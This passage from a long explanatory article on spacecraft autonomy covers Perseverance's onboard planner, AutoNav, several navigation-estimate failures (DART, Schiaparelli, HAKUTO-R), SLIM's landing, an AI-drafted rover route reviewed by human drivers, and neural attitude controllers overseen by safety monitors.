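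| | Fixed sequence | Planner's first schedule | What happens with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00 to 12:20 | 11:00 to 13:00 | 11:00 to 12:20 |
| Mast heating | 13:10 to 13:30 | 12:40 to 13:00 | 12:21 to 12:36 |
| Pictures | 13:30 to 14:00 | 13:00 to 13:30 | 12:36 to 13:06 |
| Movie | None | None | 13:06 to 13:21 |
| Rover goes to sleep | 14:15 | 13:30 | 13:21 |
| Battery at that time | 52.5% | 60% | 61.5% |

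The rover records an extra movie and still goes to sleep 54 minutes sooner than it would with the fixed sequence. The planner also helps when activities run late. If the drive had lasted until 13:40, the rover could have missed the pictures under the fixed sequence. The plan controller would have delayed them and kept the rover awake to take them, as long as the battery allowed.

### Why JPL chose a weaker search

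A greedy search can miss a schedule that would fit everything in. Suppose two half-hour activities cannot overlap. The first has higher priority and may start any time between 10:00 and 12:00, while the second must start at exactly 10:00. If the planner puts the first activity at 10:00, it has no room for the second. Remote Agent's planner would have gone back and moved the first activity. On Perseverance, the team has to anticipate the problem, for example by giving the less flexible activity a higher priority.

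In return, the search is fast and its running time is predictable. With 20 activities and 10 possible start times for each, a greedy search looks at no more than 200 placements. A search that can revise every earlier choice could, in the worst case, have to try 10²⁰ combinations. Good backtracking programs avoid most of these, but they can't guarantee in advance that they will avoid enough to finish in time. Remote Agent's planner sometimes ran out of time for this reason when its schedule became tight.

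Reich and Chien say JPL ruled out backtracking so that each run would stay below an estimated 30 seconds. According to Gaines, runs have averaged 6 seconds in flight, while Remote Agent's planner took 50 to 90 minutes. The two planners solved different problems, but Perseverance's processor has less than seven times the clock speed of Deep Space 1's, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the difference.

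The developers also wanted proof that every run would end. They derived a formula for the amount of computation, which grows at most with the cube of the number of activities if the number of preheats stays the same. Doubling the activities then multiplies the work by at most eight. The planner also limits the number of activities by considering only part of the plan file at a time and adding more as activities finish.

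Chien proved that the planner always finishes by showing that every part of the algorithm has a limited amount of work to do. One part of an early design did not fit this proof. The length of a preheat depends on when it starts, but the start time depends on how long the preheat will take. The early version solved this with a root-finding method, which guesses repeatedly until it is close enough. JPL replaced it with a table that gives the answer in a single step.

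The proof covers only whether the planner finishes. The developers relied on testing to check that the schedule is good and the temperature forecast is right.

### Testing a schedule that keeps changing

If a sol has 16 scheduling runs and each has only two possible outcomes, the day can unfold in 65,536 ways. The team could not test them all, so it mostly tested one ability at a time. Parjan and Gaines report that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 verification activities, each a group of related test cases.

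One of these groups covered dependencies between activities. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run once C had finished or if C was not in the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. When the tester made A fail, the planner correctly dropped C and still ran D and E. The rover's drivers planned to use this arrangement so that a single failure would not cancel the rest of a day's work.

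Most tests ran on a simulator that used the real flight software at six to eight times normal speed. Tests that needed the real flight computer ran on a slower testbed, and a near-copy of the rover carried out complete activities on Earth. The campaign found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating. The team addressed some anomalies by changing the software and others by adding a flight rule.

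Because Perseverance was already operating on Mars, the testers also had hundreds of sols of real plans. They converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into the new format and ran them with the planner in control. Some came from a fast drive across the crater between sols 385 and 410, which let the team compare driving distances with and without the planner.

JPL had intended to run formal Monte Carlo tests, which vary conditions at random across many simulations. It dropped them because it had the real plans, although Reich and Chien say the tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Real plans represent ordinary days well, but they only include conditions the rover has already met. Random tests might have found rare combinations like the one that stopped Remote Agent's planner in testing.

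The team can also investigate a puzzling schedule afterward. The rover sends back the conditions at the start of each scheduling run, and a program on Earth runs the same scheduling code with those conditions and records every step.

### From half an hour to every sol

JPL introduced the planner in stages, and Waldram describes most of them:

| Stage | Date | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
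| Trials on the rover's near-copy | July and November 2022 | Observations, and later a drive |
| First trial on Mars | May to July 2023 | About 30 minutes of dummy activities |
| Second trial on Mars | May to July 2023 | Dummy activities, with radio contacts, sleep and heating |
| Third trial on Mars | May to July 2023 | A whole sol of real work |
| Readiness test on the near-copy | August 2023 | Consecutive sols, planned by the operations team |
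| First release | From 5 October 2023 | Activities in a fixed order, with flexible timing |
| Second release | In use by March 2025 | Activities in a flexible order, with optional extras |

The dummy activities moved no machinery, so a mistake in the first two trials could have done little harm. The planner still had to start activities early and late, stop one that ran too long, and give up control at the end.

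In the first release, the planner could move a day's activities closer together or further apart, but it kept them in order. If the rover finished early, it went to sleep and saved the energy for later sols. In the second release, the planner could use the savings on the same sol by adding optional activities or starting a drive sooner.

JPL never turned on some of the features it had built. One was the switch group, which would have let the planner choose between a longer and a shorter version of an activity. Another was the expanding activity, which would have kept going until time or energy ran out. Waldram says the benefit of these features did not justify the effort of testing them and adapting operations to them.

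Flexible timing does not suit every part of the rover. Cycling one of the sample-handling arm's heaters on and off adds mechanical load to the arm, so the team has to keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, even though the planner would normally let it sleep between them.

### Results

According to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. In that time the rover drove 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores. In a later talk, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports over 400 plans and over 700 sols by December 2025.

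Perseverance has returned to fixed sequences for solar conjunction and for a software update, but no fault in the planner has forced it to. Nearly all the published figures come from the planner's developers, but the team's decision to keep using it while fixed sequences were still available is good evidence that it works.

By early 2025, the mission had filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of them related to operating with the onboard planner. Many of the 25 were for mistakes that people caught on the ground. Gaines counts five that involved flaws in the planner's software, and in two of those the rover lost an activity. In one case, a plan reached the rover by an unusual radio route, which exposed a flaw that made the software reject the plan.

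The planner's clearest gains are in driving. In roughly its first year, it added nearly 800 metres to the rover's drives, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive. The total is about 6% of the 13 km that Perseverance had driven under the planner by late January 2025. A longer drive can also save a sol. Parjan and Gaines describe a drive in autumn 2023 that went 70 metres further than predicted, which got the rover to its parking place for conjunction a sol early.

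The planner has also allowed the rover to make extra observations. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting in November 2024, in which the rover completed 96% of its optional activities. These added about 7.7% to the activities that the team had directly requested. The high completion rate suggests that the team was still being cautious, since a more ambitious list of optional activities would probably have had more failures.

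Chien thinks the planner contributes more by speeding up the mission's main work than by adding optional activities. A rover that ends a sol with more charge needs fewer sols just for recharging, so it reaches the next rock sooner. The time saved is harder to measure than the number of optional activities, because nobody knows exactly when the rover would have arrived otherwise.

The planner has improved the quality of some observations. SHERLOC, an arm-mounted instrument that looks for organic compounds, works best within a narrow temperature range. Fixed heating times often left it too warm, but the planner can start the heaters later on a warm day. The planner was also controlling Perseverance in July 2024, when the rover collected Sapphire Canyon, a sample from a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbes. Chien lists the sample under discoveries made with the planner in control,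 but scientists chose the rock, and the rover could have drilled it with a fixed sequence.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* reported in October 2026 that a paper had credited the planner with raising the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as productivity and what the baseline was. A gain of that size is plausible, given the 7.7% from optional activities, the longer drives, and the fewer recharging sols.

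Any baseline must be partly estimated, because Perseverance cannot repeat a sol using the old method. Researchers could simulate how the old method would have handled the same plans, but the result would depend on how much margin they assumed. They could instead compare the rover's record before and after October 2023, but its terrain and power supply had changed by then, and its team had gained experience. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, say only that idle time has fallen "significantly".

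A 10% gain would be well below the figure for Curiosity, whose activities took 28% less time than planned. The two figures measure different things, and Perseverance still spends some of the saved time waiting for scientists to choose a target. In the planner's first months, about 20% of the energy savings also went unused because the battery had reached its limit.

Part of the old problem also remains in planning on the ground. The team checks each plan against its own battery forecast before sending it, and Waldram says this forecast is still too pessimistic, so the team asks for less than the rover could do. The planner can make up some of the difference, but only if the plan file contains enough optional work.

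### Faults stay with fault protection

The On Board Planner reschedules after a failed activity but does not diagnose the hardware. If a wheel motor stalls and the drive stops, the planner receives a report that the drive has failed. It drops any activities that required a successful drive, keeps the others, and makes a new schedule. Fault protection responds to the motor's condition, and people on Earth look for the cause, such as a rock, a cold motor or a bad sensor.

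JPL built the planner on top of the rover's existing protections against human mistakes. The planner starts activities by calling ordinary command sequences, and its requests to sleep or wake go through the same checks as a request from Earth. It cannot reschedule a radio contact. Fault monitors check the battery, power and temperatures whether or not the planner is running, and JPL added new ones for battery charge and errors in the plan.

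This arrangement is close to the one that made CASPER acceptable on EO-1, and it limits the harm that a bad schedule can do. Most planner errors would make the rover miss an observation or waste some energy. The arrangement is weakest where the planner and the protections share information. If a thermometer reads too high, the planner may cut the heating short, and a fault monitor that relies on the same thermometer will not detect the error.

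### Driving and choosing targets

Perseverance's driving software runs a separate closed loop. The planner decides when a drive starts, and a system called AutoNav steers. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how AutoNav photographs the ground as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and finds a path between waypoints. People choose the waypoints, except on a few drives such as those of December 2025. A vision-capable AI planned the route for those drives, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

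JPL says that AutoNav has evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance driven, compared with about 5% for the first version on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The rover was free to steer around obstacles for a smaller share, about 75% of the distance up to December 2025, according to *Roving on the Edge* by Maimone, Verma and colleagues. For most of the remaining distance, it followed a path sent from Earth, in some cases while still mapping the ground.

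Perseverance averaged 93 metres an hour when it could avoid obstacles by itself, compared with 82 when it followed a set path. The team may have used set paths on harder ground, which could explain the difference. A second processor with extra image-processing hardware makes the rover's autonomous driving speed possible. Perseverance set a one-sol record of 411.7 metres in June 2025, with AutoNav steering for 403 of them, and on 11 October 2026 it passed Opportunity's record for the total distance driven on another world.

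The driving loop relies on cameras to measure how far the rover has actually moved. The rover compares successive pictures of the ground, which shows whether its wheels are slipping. This method has worked 99.83% of the time. But on one 75-metre stretch in late 2024, the ground was so featureless that the method failed 34 times, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, the team turned off the usual response to such failures and required one good measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward.

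In February 2026 the rover also began finding its own position by matching its images to a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a commercial processor with some faulty memory, so the software repeats it and accepts an answer only when two runs agree. On the first full attempt, one run failed and the next two matched.

In another loop, a program called AEGIS finds rocks in the rover's pictures and selects one for an instrument to examine, using criteria set by scientists. JPL first used AEGIS on earlier rovers. It is most useful just after a drive, when the team cannot yet pick a rock itself. A similar program for PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm, adjusts how the instrument samples a rock based on its measurements so far.

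## Three spacecraft that acted on wrong beliefs

When Perseverance loses track of how far it has driven, it can stop and wait for people on Earth. A spacecraft approaching a satellite or descending to a surface usually can't, so its software has to act on its current estimates of position, speed and orientation. Those estimates were badly wrong on three spacecraft, in 2005, 2016 and 2023. The first hit the satellite it was meant to approach, and the other two, both landers, crashed. Most of the equipment was working, including the landers' altitude sensors.

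Navigation software usually updates its estimate in two steps. It predicts the craft's new position from the last estimate, then uses a sensor reading to correct the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the software ignores the sensor, and at 1 the reading replaces the prediction. A very large gap between measurement and prediction means something is wrong with either the sensor or the estimate. On all three spacecraft, engineers had decided before launch how the software would respond to such a gap.

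### DART and the error that kept coming back

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005. (It is unrelated to the later spacecraft of the same name that hit an asteroid.) During a 24-hour mission, DART was to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. Export controls kept the investigators' full report from the public, but NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* summarises their main findings.

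At long range, DART navigated with GPS receivers. If its predicted and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the primary receiver's readings, including a velocity that was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Each reset put this error into the new estimate, so the prediction drifted away from the measured position and the software reset again about three minutes later. At that rate, it would have reset about 200 times before the collision, just under 11 hours into the mission.

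A higher gain would have broken the cycle. A simplified example with invented gains shows why. Suppose the software corrects its position once a second but never corrects its velocity. Each second, the velocity error adds 0.6 metres to the gap between prediction and measurement, and the correction removes a fraction of the gap equal to the gain. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, at 0.6 metres divided by the gain. It would settle at 6 metres with a gain of 0.1 and at 60 metres with a gain of 0.01. If the software resets whenever the gap reaches 30 metres, it never resets with the higher gain but resets about every 70 seconds with the lower one.

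DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch and skipped testing the change on the flight hardware and software because of schedule pressure. The investigators found that the original gain would have stopped the resets.

The team also knew about the receiver's velocity error but had never put in the fix. Most of them thought the software didn't use the velocity reading, because they didn't know that a change had made the reset use it. Their tests used a simulated receiver with no velocity error, so the problem could not appear in them.

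The wrong estimates made DART appear off course, and its guidance system kept firing the thrusters to correct errors that weren't there. This used propellant much faster than planned. A separate flaw overstated how much had been used, so DART ended its mission with about 30% of its propellant left. NASA calculates that the remainder would have extended the mission by only minutes.

By then, DART had already hit MUBLCOM. Its close-range sensor bounced laser light off targets on the satellite. Between 500 and 200 metres away, the sensor was to supply only the satellite's direction, and within 200 metres it could also supply the distance. But the software would start using the distance only after DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It continued to receive accurate directions without a distance,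 and those directions kept it pointed straight at MUBLCOM.

The collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact but relied on the same navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its software estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. Both craft survived, and the collision pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit.

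Ground controllers noticed the navigation trouble before DART began its final approach, then watched the propellant run down. They couldn't intervene because DART was designed without a way to receive commands, in keeping with its aim of demonstrating autonomy. Signal delay did not make autonomy necessary, because a radio signal reaches Earth orbit in a fraction of a second.

### Schiaparelli's altitude below the ground

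Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) lander, built to test a way of landing on Mars before a larger mission. It crashed on 19 October 2016. In *EXOMARS 2016*, ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), reported the findings of an independent inquiry.

The lander kept track of its orientation by adding up readings from a rotation sensor. When the parachute inflated, at about twice the speed of sound, it made the lander swing faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to show that it had saturated, and while that flag was on, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

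Engineers believed the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate their simulations had shown was possible, that would have added an error of about 2 degrees. But the flag stayed set for much longer, and the error reached about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

This did no harm until the radar came on nearly a minute later. The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, and the software converted the distance to an altitude:

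altitude = measured distance × cos(tilt)

A lander hanging upright 4 km above the ground has a tilt of zero, the cosine of which is 1, so its calculated altitude is 4 km. If the estimated tilt is 165 degrees instead, the cosine is −0.97 and the calculated altitude is 3.9 km below the ground.

The software compared the radar's measurements with those from its motion sensors, and they disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that a radar fault would cause any such disagreement. But the lander could not land without the radar, so after five seconds the software used the radar's readings anyway, without checking whether its estimate of the tilt was wrong.

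| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Parachute deployment begins, and the rotation sensor saturates soon afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | Radar comes on |
| 14:46:46 | Software accepts the radar readings despite the disagreement |
| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
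| 14:48:05 | Expected landing time |

The software released the parachute because the computed altitude was below the release limit. It was designed to shut down the thrusters when an energy figure calculated from altitude and speed was low enough. At a computed altitude of −3.6 km, the altitude term was negative, and the lander's kinetic energy would have outweighed it only at a speed of more than 160 metres per second. The thrusters therefore ran for only the minimum three seconds. The software then switched to its surface mode and started the instruments while the lander was still falling.

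Several observations could have exposed the error. The inquiry board points out that altitude cannot be negative and cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky. The board believes the lander could still have landed, because the radar could have supplied its tilt relative to the vertical.

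People on Earth could not have helped, because the lander hit the ground about two minutes after the parachute opened, and a signal from Mars takes longer than that to arrive.

The board traced the failure to decisions made long before the flight. The simulations understated the swinging because they left out rapid changes in the parachute's inflated area, and JPL's more detailed model produced many cases beyond the sensor's range. After the supplier delivered the sensor, nobody tested how it behaved when saturated. The project was short of money throughout and gave up its backup electronics, and the rush to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in fault protection.

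### HAKUTO-R and the crater rim

HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Tokyo company ispace, began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japan time. ispace (2023) published its findings a month later.

The lander's measured altitude jumped when its route crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. This reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classed the sensor as faulty and stopped using it. ispace had included this filter to protect the lander from a failing altimeter. The altimeter, a laser rangefinder, was correct, according to Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*, which drew on a company briefing. After rejecting the altimeter, the computer relied on a calculation from its expected altitude, according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused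 by a crater*.

The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. Its computed altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. A free fall from 5 km on the Moon takes about 80 seconds and ends at nearly 130 metres per second.

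The cliff accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace does not explain the rest, but an altitude estimate can easily drift without corrections from an altimeter.

ispace names a late change of landing site as a major contributing factor. It moved the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta reports that the company had tested extensively for a site on the plains of Lacus Somniorum and chose Atlas only a month before the launch in December 2022. Over a plain, a sudden 3 km jump would almost certainly mean a broken altimeter, so the filter made sense for the old site.

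The Moon is close enough for controllers on Earth to have helped, since a signal takes only 1.3 seconds each way. They had a clear warning at the scheduled landing time, when the computed altitude was zero but the lander had not touched the surface. To save the lander, they would have had to recognise the error and make the software accept the altimeter's readings again before the fuel ran out. ispace mentions no command to do this in its account.

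ispace modified its software for the next mission and chose the approach to the landing site carefully, its chief technology officer told Nature. That lander crashed too, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

### A failed sensor or a wrong estimate?

None of these investigations considered whether a model-based reasoning engine would have done better, so the following analysis is not one of their findings. In each failure, a reading did not match a prediction, which is the starting point for consistency-based diagnosis. The two main hypotheses were a failed sensor and a wrong estimate.

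| Craft | What the software held to be true | What was true | What the software treated as wrong | What was wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 130 metres from the satellite and retreating | At the satellite and closing | Its estimate | The receiver's velocity reading |
| Schiaparelli | Almost upside down and below ground | Upright and about 3.7 km up | The radar | Its estimate of the tilt |
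| HAKUTO-R | At the surface | About 5 km up | The altimeter | Its estimate of the altitude |

A fixed rule about whether to trust a sensor or the software's own estimate would not have saved all three spacecraft. DART's software restarted its estimate from a sensor that was slightly wrong, while HAKUTO-R's rejected a sensor that was right. The software needed more evidence to decide whether to trust the sensor, and with a fuller model it could have worked out what evidence to look for.

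Schiaparelli is the easiest case. If the stored tilt was correct, the radar was pointing at the sky and should have received no echoes from the ground. A broken radar might have produced false echoes, but they would have had to resemble those of a normal descent. A wrong tilt explained the readings much better, and the rotation sensor had already set its out-of-range flag. An engine whose model allowed the tilt estimate to be invalid could have reached this diagnosis, even if nobody had foreseen how long the flag would last.

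A one-line check for negative altitude would have detected the problem as well as a model. A model's advantage would have been finding another source of tilt data, but the lander could have used that source only if engineers had also written a landing mode for it. Livingstone itself would have been a poor choice because it had difficulty with continuous quantities such as tilt. Its successor also had delays on EO-1, and Schiaparelli had only 30 seconds between switching on its radar and releasing its parachute.

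On HAKUTO-R, a model with a terrain map would have predicted a jump of about 3 km in the altimeter reading at the crater rim. The reading from a failed altimeter could have jumped at any point and by any amount, so a jump of the right size in the right place would have been strong evidence that the altimeter was working. But the map would have had to cover the new route, and a team that had not simulated that terrain properly might not have put it in the onboard model either.

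Even without a map, the software could have detected that the lander was still descending after its estimated altitude reached zero. This would have shown that the estimate was wrong, though perhaps too late, depending on how much fuel remained. To correct the estimate, the lander only had to start using its altimeter again.

DART's repeated resets were the useful evidence. A reset should correct a one-off error in the estimate, but an error in the receiver will return every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a biased receiver, and that another reset within three minutes is certain if the receiver is biased but has a 1% chance after a one-off error. The second reset then reduces the odds to 10 to 1 against a biased receiver, and the third makes them 10 to 1 in favour. An engine that stored earlier resets could have identified the receiver as the likely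 cause about six minutes after the first reset.

Livingstone could have diagnosed the fault only if its model included a receiver whose measurements were slightly wrong. DART's engineers had analysed the complete loss of navigation components but not degraded performance. They also required the software to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second. A Livingstone model built on that requirement would probably have put an error of 0.6 metres per second in its coarse "normal" range and reported no fault.

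Preventing the collision would have taken less reasoning. DART estimated that it was 130 metres from MUBLCOM, well within the range at which its laser sensor could measure distance. If the software had switched to those measurements based on estimated distance, without requiring the craft to pass through a small sphere, it would probably have detected how close the craft was. The investigators recommended a more general safeguard, a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors.

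A fuller model would therefore have been most likely to help the two landers, where the contradictions were large. Engineers would still have had to think of biased receivers and crater rims, which they had left out of their tests.

### SLIM's broken engine

Japan's SLIM lander had the opposite problem in January 2024, when its hardware failed but its position estimate was good. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) built it to land within 100 metres of a chosen point on the Moon. During the approach, SLIM matched craters in its camera images to an onboard map 14 times, all correctly. At an altitude of about 50 metres, it was 3 to 4 metres horizontally from its target.

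Then the combined thrust of SLIM's two main engines fell to about 55%. Sakai (2024), in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Results from the Moon Landing*, presents accelerometer data that show the drop and a camera image of what looks like a falling engine nozzle. Sakai (2024), the project manager, later described the probable cause in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM) Project review press briefing*. Propellant pressure was already low near the end of the flight, and the small thrusters reduced it further by firing at the same time as the main engines. One main engine failed to ignite for about a second while propellant collected inside it. When the pressure recovered, the propellant ignited all at once and broke the nozzle.

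The remaining engine could barely support SLIM's weight, and its off-centre thrust pushed the craft sideways. The software detected an abnormality at the end of the hover and changed mode. It kept the engine firing, tilted the craft to reduce the sideways motion and released two small rovers about 5 metres above the ground. SLIM touched down 34 seconds after the failure, about 55 metres east of its target. It was descending at about 1.4 metres per second, more slowly than designed, but its sideways speed and angle were outside their limits. It came to rest with its engines pointing up and its solar panels facing away from the Sun.

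SLIM's software followed a sequence that engineers had prepared for abnormal situations, according to Sakai, Sawai and colleagues (2024) in *Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)*. It did not have to work out that a nozzle had broken. This approach is closer to conventional fault protection than to Livingstone's reasoning. It worked because SLIM had a second engine and a good estimate of its position. If a lander's altitude estimate had been wrong by 5 km, the same sequence might have released the rovers far above the ground.

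JAXA relied partly on people to guard against a wrong position estimate. *Ground-In-The-Loop Backup System for SLIM's Vision-based Navigation* (Ishida, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of three operators and a supervisor who checked each position fix during the descent. One operator compared the lander's latest picture with the view expected from that position. The other two checked separate position calculations made on the ground. The supervisor could then replace the lander's fix or cancel it. The team had five seconds to decide, because during the main braking phase a correction had to reach SLIM before a 45-second pause in engine firing ended. JAXA could have automated the whole process but considered the decision too critical to automate.

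All 14 fixes were correct, so the team had nothing to override. The system covered only the image-based position, so it could not have helped with the engine. But it shows that a lunar mission can let people correct a lander's estimate during descent, which is impossible at Mars.

People also protected SLIM after it landed. The solar panels were producing no power, so controllers saved the descent data and some pictures. They then disconnected the battery at 2:57 a.m., about two and a half hours after touchdown, when it had about 12% of its charge left. JAXA's *Outcome for the Smart Lander for Investigating Moon (SLIM)'s Moon Landing* (2024) said the lander might recover when the sunlight shifted to the west. Contact resumed on 28 January, and SLIM survived three lunar nights, although JAXA had not designed it to survive any.

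## Learned models in spacecraft planning and control

Livingstone could diagnose faults only in parts that someone had described, and HAKUTO-R's software rejected correct altimeter readings because nobody had prepared it for a crater rim. Training a model instead of writing one might avoid such gaps. Engineers give a program many examples or simulated attempts, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. The trained model can handle a photograph, or a combination of readings, that nobody listed in advance. But engineers can't check what it has learned part by part, as they could with Livingstone's description of a valve.

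Attitude control, which turns a spacecraft and holds it steady, shows the difference on a small scale. The German satellite InnoCube has an ordinary controller that, without a few refinements, fits on one line:

torque = −(k₁ × pointing error) − (k₂ × rotation rate)

An engineer can see that doubling the pointing error doubles the correction, and that raising k₂ will damp an overshoot. InnoCube also carries a neural network trained for the same job, which *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes in detail. The network takes in 39 numbers, passes them through three layers of 64 units and outputs three torques. A network of that shape has about 11,000 adjustable weights, and no single weight controls overshoot as k₂ does.

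Engineers have to retrain the network to change its behaviour. The first version was trained with no limit on how fast the satellite could turn. After a limit of 20 degrees per second was introduced, the team added a penalty for fast rotation to the training score and trained the network for another billion simulated time steps. They also penalised abrupt changes in torque, in case the network learned to raise its score by jerking the wheels back and forth.

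Learned models also change how teams test spacecraft. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that mathematical proofs about neural networks still work only for small problems over short periods. Spacecraft teams often test software on recorded data, but a recording can't show where the craft would have gone after a different command. Hobbs and colleagues therefore connect the controller to a simulator that responds to its commands, then add the flight processor, and later real wheels and circuit boards. They describe a "trust gap" in which too little testing leaves engineers without enough trust in these systems to test them further.

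### Two drives on Mars

People have planned Mars rover routes for 28 years, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL instead used Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also interpret images, to plan the routes for two of Perseverance's drives.

JPL's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. According to JPL, Claude worked from images taken by HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and maps of the terrain's slope. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built this path from ten-metre segments, reviewed its draft and revised the waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates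 from the Mars Exploration Rover mission.

The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover that the mission uses every day. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards.

People also reviewed the route. One section passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and Spirit got stuck in it permanently in 2009.

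The edited plans went to Mars over NASA's Deep Space Network. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours at about 98 metres an hour, close to the rover's average when it avoids obstacles by itself.

The drivers changed the route before it was sent to Mars, and Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* also mentions manual changes, so JPL's description of the route as created "without the input of human route planners" can apply at most to the draft. Claude did not close the loop, because it finished its work before the rover moved, people could alter or reject any waypoint, and it had no part in responding to what the rover encountered on the way.

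According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time, but the company has a commercial interest in the result and gives no measured times. Two successful drives are too few to show how often such a route would be unsafe. A stronger test would have people and the model plan many routes over the same ground, then compare the hazards each missed and the corrections their routes needed.

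### Networks that turned satellites

On 30 October 2025, InnoCube's network controlled the satellite's attitude in a closed loop. The 4.2 kg satellite had been in orbit since January 2025. Once a second, the network read the satellite's state and issued new torques to three reaction wheels. It brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the test. Djebko and colleagues call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit.

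The team had trained the network entirely in simulation, without the faults that the real wheels showed. The wheels could take up to 20 seconds to respond after power-on, and at low speeds they sometimes failed to respond to commands or gave false speed readings. The network still reached its targets, though less quickly than in the simulator. In one test it repeated the same turn six times, with two minutes for each. In orbit, the satellite spent between 24 and 76 seconds of each two-minute slot settled on its target, compared with 82 to 84 seconds in simulation.

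The software used only gyroscopes to estimate the satellite's orientation, adding up their rotation readings as on Schiaparelli. The figures therefore measure how well the satellite followed that estimate, not its pointing accuracy relative to the stars, which the experiment did not require.

A separate program, the Safety Cage, could override the network. It capped the torque and speed of the wheels and monitored the satellite's readings. If a reading crossed a limit, it switched the controller off and left the satellite idle until an operator reset it. Idling is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. Each unsupervised experiment could last no more than 15 minutes.

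In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of another small satellite, within a single orbit and without human intervention. This flight also carried two safeguards. A watchdog checked for signs that the network was approaching a situation nobody had verified, and guardrails compared the satellite's state and the network's commands with fixed limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", without any control, so the flight could show how they would have responded but not whether they could rescue the satellite.

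It makes sense to give neural networks control of a satellite's orientation first. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a satellite pointing the wrong way may lose power or contact, but that these risks are easier to manage than those of letting a network move the satellite from place to place.

### Choosing what to photograph

Other companies have tested software that decides what a satellite should do next. On 24 August 2026, Shield AI (2026), a defence company, announced that its Hivemind software had run on a satellite belonging to NOVI Space. Hivemind balanced requests for images against the spacecraft's battery charge, health and required pointing direction. It managed one real satellite and five virtual ones.

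A program called SAFE, made by the simulation company Sedaro, had to approve each command before the satellite carried it out. Sedaro says that SAFE runs on a simulator of the satellite. In 24 hours, the satellite executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and SAFE had approved, or about one every eight minutes. Shield AI does not say how many commands SAFE rejected, which would be more useful for judging both programs. If SAFE rejected none, the run tested Hivemind but hardly tested SAFE. Shield AI also credits NOVI's operators with "verification and validation", without explaining whether they could block a command during the run. It does not specify how much of Hivemind's decision-making is learned.

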